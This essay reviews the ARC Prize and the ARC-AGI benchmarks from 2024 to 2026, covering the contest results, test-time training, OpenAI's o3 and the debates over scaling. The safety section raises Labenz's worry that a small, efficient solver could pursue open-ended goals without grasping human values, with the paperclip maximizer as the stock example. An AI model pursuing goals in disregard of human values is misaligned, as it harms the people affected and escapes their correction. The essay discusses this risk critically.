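Another common objection was that solving the puzzles would have no practical value, because little of use had come from AI systems mastering Go, poker and chess. Knoop answered that beating ARC-AGI was necessary for AGI but not sufficient. He compared a solution to the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, which researchers had to develop and scale up before it was much use.

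Knoop did expect one early benefit, reliability. Zapier had built AI bots that could act without supervision, but customers mostly trusted them with jobs where a mistake would do little harm. Knoop told Labenz about a system at Zapier that chose which channel to post a message in on Slack, a workplace chat service. It posted a user's content in a channel that Zapier shared with another company, and Zapier then had to add fixed rules about where it could post. Knoop argued that a program that solved ARC-AGI could take a few examples of what somebody wanted and apply them exactly in situations that were new to it.

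Labenz was not convinced that this was the same problem. A human assistant who mishandles an email from someone's former boss usually needs more information, not more intelligence. Knoop agreed that a good system would ask for it. The target score is also awkward for Knoop's argument, because a program that wins the Grand Prize can still get 15 puzzles in 100 wrong. If an automated job has five steps, each with an 85% chance of success, the whole job succeeds only 44% of the time. Knoop had seen errors accumulate this way when Zapier first chained language-model steps together.

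Mitchell and Greenblatt also doubted that the puzzles had much to do with AGI. Mitchell disliked the new name "ARC-AGI" because she did not think that solving ARC would necessarily lead to AGI. Greenblatt thought that a determined team could raise its score a great deal without improving at anything more important, and he preferred tests of whether AI can do the work of research scientists and engineers. Knoop's description of the puzzles as "necessary but not sufficient" doesn't really address their doubts, because a system that solved the puzzles might still be a long way from AGI, even if every AGI could solve them.

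### Safety and regulation

Labenz objected to the word "stalled", but he agreed with the founders that it was important that the best models still struggled with the puzzles. When he solved one himself, the rule came to him in a flash of insight, something he had seen very little of from language models. An AI scientist would need such insight to produce hypotheses worth testing.

Labenz worried about the kind of system that might win. Before language models became dominant, AI safety researchers had feared small, highly capable programs that would pursue a goal without understanding human values well enough to know when to stop. The standard example is the "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Labenz thought that language models such as Claude understood a good deal about human values. A program that could solve an ARC-AGI task with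 one cent's worth of computing would, he thought, probably be too small to have that understanding, and it might be dangerous if people later developed it to pursue open-ended goals. He hoped the winning approach would combine a language model with more powerful problem-solving modules. Greenblatt's system roughly did this, but it was not eligible for the prize.

Labenz raised this worry in his introduction, so Knoop did not answer it directly. Knoop did say that he expected the first uses of AGI to be "really, really boring", mainly making existing software more reliable, and further abilities to arrive step by step. He therefore thought regulators should look at what systems can and can't do before deciding what to allow. He told Sequoia's interviewers that fears of superintelligence rested on theory, not evidence, and that rules based on them would cut off good futures too early. He had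 already argued on launch day, in the No Priors podcast episode *How the ARC Prize is democratizing the race to AGI*, that regulating AGI before discovering its full potential is dangerous.

Greenblatt criticised Knoop for opposing SB 1047, a California bill, on the grounds that language models would not scale to AGI. Greenblatt wrote that anyone who takes that position had better be right about scaling. The bill applied only to companies that spent at least $100 million on training a model, and it required them to test for dangerous abilities and take precautions if they found any. That approach is close to Knoop's own principle of judging systems by what they can do. The bill would not have addressed Labenz's worry, though, because a small, efficient solver would cost far less than $100 million to train.

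Knoop's view partly addresses that worry. If abilities arrive gradually, there should be time to notice that a puzzle solver is turning into something that can act in the world, and Labenz was worried only about what would happen after that. But gradual progress would not give such a system any understanding of human values. It also helps regulators only if they can still act on what they learn, and the prize required winners to publish their code, which nobody can recall once it is public. Early tests also may not reveal what a system can do. GPT-4o had been available for about a month when Greenblatt posted his result, and anyone who had judged it by direct prompting would have badly underestimated what it could do when combined with a search.

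## Did the competition do what its founders wanted?

Nobody won the Grand Prize in 2024. OpenAI passed 85% on the original puzzles that December with a closed model that was ineligible to enter. Open entries passed 85% on a harder set two years later. Knoop had wanted more people working on new ideas, a public measure of progress, and a solution that others could learn from. The competition helped with all three, but the idea that made the most difference came from the large laboratories.

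### The 2024 results

In his review of the first contest for ARC Prize (2024), Knoop counted 1,430 teams, compared with about 265 in the last ARCathon. The contest received 17,789 entries, and researchers also submitted 47 papers. Knoop knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had changed their plans to work on the puzzles, and several large companies told the organisers that they had started their own projects.

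The best score on the private evaluation set rose from 33% to 55.5%, so Knoop was right to expect somebody to pass 50% that year. Two teams account for most of the rise. MindsAI scored 55.5% and the ARChitects scored 53.5%, while the next best entries scored 40%, barely above the record in the contest's first weeks.

Some of the improvement could be overfitting, since teams had by then tried thousands of programs on the same 100 tasks. Knoop acknowledged the risk. Jeremy Berman's score of 53.6% on the second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, is somewhat reassuring because it came from different hidden tasks. He had a commercial language model write programs and then improve the best ones. Knoop was surprised that the two leaderboards had stayed so close when entrants on the second could spend 1,000 times as much. A bigger budget was evidently not enough on its own to reach 85%.

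### Training during the test

Most of the gain came from test-time training. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use. With test-time training, the program makes a small set of practice puzzles out of each hidden task and trains the model on them before answering.

In the made-up task from earlier, every cell enclosed by a green shape turns yellow, and there are three example pairs. The program can hide the output of one pair and treat the other two as the examples, which gives a practice puzzle with a known answer. Repeating this for each pair gives three puzzles. A grid has eight orientations, counting rotations and mirror images, so three puzzles become 24, and swapping the colours turns 24 into thousands. In some versions red shapes fill with blue, so the model cannot do well by learning that yellow goes inside green. After training briefly on these puzzles, the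 model attempts the real test grid.

MindsAI combined this with a vote. The model solved several rotated and recoloured versions of the test, the program undid the changes, and the most common answer won. *Don’t throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), which describes the method, reports that voting multiplied the score on the private set by 2.6 and that test-time training raised it by a further factor of about three.

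Chollet had said that language models fail on new problems because they do not learn while they work. The best entries succeeded by making the models do so, which fits his argument quite well. But the idea was older than the prize, since MindsAI had already used it to tie for first place in the 2023 ARCathon.

The prize got more people to try test-time training and publish what they found. The ARChitects used it, and a paper on it by Akyürek and colleagues won $20,000. The top paper prize, $50,000, went to Li and colleagues, who compared models that write a program for a task with models that draw the answer directly. The two kinds of model tended to solve different tasks, so a combination did better than either alone.

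### The team that did not publish

MindsAI would not release its code, so it gave up the $25,000 first prize, which went to the ARChitects. Knoop concluded that the prize's incentives did not suit startups. He said the big surprise of 2024 was how many startups had joined, although Labenz had warned him in the first weeks that a team might prefer to keep a valuable method to itself.

The refusal did little harm to other researchers. The ARChitects had published an entry that scored only two points less, a difference that could easily be chance on 100 tasks, and the description of MindsAI's method came out the following June. But a team with a 30-point lead could also have refused, leaving other researchers without a comparable method to study.

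In 2025 the organisers began requiring teams to publish their solutions before receiving official scores on the private set, so a team can no longer see its official result and then decide whether to share its method. ARC Prize kept the rule for 2026. MindsAI entered again in 2025 and this time published its solution. ARC Prize lists the team in third place, with 12.6% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

### OpenAI's o3

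On 6 December 2024 Knoop wrote that ARC-AGI had survived five months of intense scrutiny with a large prize on offer, and that this was strong evidence that no solution existed yet. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced one with o3, a successor to the reasoning model o1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private evaluation set with six attempts sampled per task and 87.5% with 1,024, whereas GPT-4o had scored 5%.

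The larger run used 172 times as much computing, or a little over seven doublings, so each doubling added about 1.6 points. Greenblatt had gained about three points per doubling with GPT-4o, but he started from a much lower score, with more easy tasks left to solve.

ARC Prize now puts o3's cost at $26 per task for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger one. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task. The o3 figures are estimates, because OpenAI had not yet set a price, and they are not all consistent. In *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, Willison (2024) noted a cost of $6,677 for the smaller run on the 400 public tasks. ARC Prize's table now gives $66,772 for that run, but at its stated price of $80 per million tokens, the total would be about $8,900. Even the lowest o3 estimate is far above the limit of roughly ten cents per task for Kaggle entries.

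OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training set. That was legitimate, since the set exists for training and contest entrants used it too. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so nobody could tell how much of the score came from practice with the format. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released to customers in April 2025 was a different version.

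o3's result won no money because the second leaderboard had no prizes and the model met almost none of the main contest's conditions. OpenAI kept its code and weights secret and ran it on its own servers at a far higher cost than the contest allowed. ARC Prize said it would keep running the Grand Prize competition until someone produced an efficient, open-source solution that scored 85%.

It did bring the benchmark a great deal of attention. ARC Prize presented the scores alongside Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at the end of the company's "12 Days of OpenAI" series of announcements. A leading laboratory was using puzzles that few AI researchers had heard of a year earlier to introduce its most important model. That publicity did more for Knoop's second goal than any entry in the contest had.

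### Did o3 vindicate scaling?

On launch day Chollet had told Patel that he doubted a language model would reach 80% within a year. If one did, he added, people should look at how, because a model trained on enough similar puzzles could still be relying on memory. o3 passed 80% in six months. Whether that refutes his forecast depends partly on whether o3 is a language model in the sense he meant.

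Chollet thought o3 was something new. Four years of making models larger had raised the score from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. He wrote that no amount of extra computing would have got GPT-4 to o3's level, and concluded that "further progress is about new ideas." On his account, o3 puts together a new solution for each task instead of just fetching a stored solution pattern. It does this by searching through many possible chains of reasoning, with some other model presumably evaluating which are promising.

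Chollet also wrote that "architecture is everything", but OpenAI had not disclosed o3's architecture, and he admitted that he could only speculate about how it worked. The comparison with GPT-4o is much better evidence, though it shows only that something other than size made the difference.

Believers in scaling could also say that they had expected a model that deliberates, as Patel had told Chollet. o3 looks very much like one, and it did better when OpenAI gave it more computing power. It is less like the program synthesis that Chollet had recommended. Chollet himself pointed out that o3's "programs" are steps written in ordinary language, which a computer cannot run and check against the examples as it can a Python program.

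Knoop was right that larger versions of models like GPT-4 would not solve the puzzles alone, but he was wrong that progress had stalled. OpenAI released a preview of o1 three months after the prize's launch, so it had probably started developing the model before then. Chollet recalled that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had hinted at similar research in June 2023, a year before the launch. Knoop seems to have been right that the laboratories were working on new ideas in private, but that counts against his hope that an outsider would find the breakthrough.

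By December 2024 Knoop thought progress was "no longer stalled", and he called o1 the biggest leap in a commercial model's ability to generalise since GPT-2 in 2019. He gave the prize part of the credit for a "massive vibe shift" away from faith in scale. It is believable that the prize helped change opinion, but the dates make it hard to credit the prize with changing the models themselves.

The new idea soon became public. Chollet had hoped the 2025 competition would produce an open version of o3. In January 2025, before that competition opened, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 and described how it had trained the model.

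A year later, in a post for ARC Prize (2025), Knoop ranked reasoning systems with the invention of language models but still thought AGI needed new ideas. For 2025 he singled out the "refinement loop", in which a system makes an attempt, checks it and uses what went wrong to make a better one. The Decoder described an example from the company Poetiq, whose software had GPT-5.2 write code for each task, ran the code, fixed the errors and combined several runs. Greenblatt had used a similar method in the first week of the prize, and models had since become much better at it, so the example is weak evidence that new ideas matter more than stronger models.

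### The contests of 2025 and 2026

The organisers announced the ARC Prize Foundation in January 2025. ARC Prize began taking public donations in February and sent recommendations for the US government's AI Action Plan in March, so it was at least trying to reach the policymakers Knoop had in mind. ARC-AGI-2 came out the same month, in the same format as the original but with tasks harder for machines. People with no training had solved every task. Chollet had guessed that o3 would score under 30% on it, and in May he and his colleagues reported that it scored 3%.

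The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams, about the same number as the first contest, but nearly twice as many papers as before. The top score was 24%, at a cost of 20 cents per task (ARC Prize, 2025). The winners, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget, worked for the chipmaker NVIDIA and had adapted a model with four billion parameters. They were not the outsiders Knoop had imagined, although their model was smaller than the seven-billion-parameter one he had guessed would be enough to score 85%.

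For 2026 the organisers offered $2 million and ran two Kaggle competitions, one on ARC-AGI-2 and one on the new ARC-AGI-3. The foundation released the results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, and all the winning solutions are open source and run offline.

EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) says that Chen received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. The terms differed somewhat from those Knoop had announced in 2024. In March 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* promised the Grand Prize to the top score, whatever it was, because this was the benchmark's last year in the contest. ARC Prize later set the Grand Prize at $275,000, to go to the best written account of a solution, and offered a separate $150,000 bonus for reaching 85%.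 Four teams shared the bonus.

Still, Chen met the main conditions of 2024 on harder puzzles. This took two and a half years, and Knoop had expected it to take years.

Interest had also grown by then. The two competitions of 2026 drew 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries, and researchers submitted 708 papers. The number of people taking part grew somewhat less than these totals did, because a team could enter both competitions and AI had made code and papers much quicker to write. But even half as many teams would have been nearly three times the number in 2024.

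### Open entries and closed models

The best results of the contest entrants and of the commercial laboratories are now much closer than they were.

| Benchmark | Best published contest entry | Best commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 2024 | 53.5% (the ARChitects) | 87.5% (o3) |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2026 | 91.25% (Chen) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | 72.56% (Tufa Labs) | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, standard setup); 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, adapted setup) |

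The comparison is rough, because ARC Prize scores contest entries on the private tasks and commercial models on the semi-private ones. Their budgets differ much more than their scores. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists a budget of $50 per contest entry for 120 tasks, about 42 cents each, and includes other systems that cost up to $10,000 to run.

The gap shrank from 34 points in 2024 to less than five on ARC-AGI-2, which is good evidence that a small, open system can do what once took a laboratory's best model. It does not show that the entrants did this independently. NVIDIA's winning team started from an existing model, and so did Tufa Labs when it won a prize halfway through the ARC-AGI-3 contest. ARC Prize (2026) describes Tufa Labs' system as a small open-source language model that writes and runs Python. Entrants could also use commercial models without limit while developing their programs.

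ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of allowed actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed on their first try. A system gets 100% by completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

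The best verified score was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. OpenAI thought the test setup was a major cause of the low scores. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it could keep its reasoning from move to move and condense a long history to make room for more. Zeng and colleagues had Claude models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan the next moves. This method scored 99% on the public games.

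Newer models then raised the scores on the standard setup as well. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, at a cost of $26,000. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The same figures show that it scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 also requires a score of 100%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, but only an open entry can win it, and nobody has.

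The choice of setup is a problem for Knoop's idea of a public measure. Faisal reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on the standard setup and 97.5% on an adapted one. Depending on which score they saw, people would think the model could do half of what a person can do in these games or that it had nearly caught up. The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher score is more informative about what AI can now do, as Greenblatt's work with GPT-4o had already suggested.

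The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas. This may depart from Chollet's view after o3 that AGI will have arrived once nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Most people find it hard to invent things, so a system could fail a test of invention and still be as general as they are.
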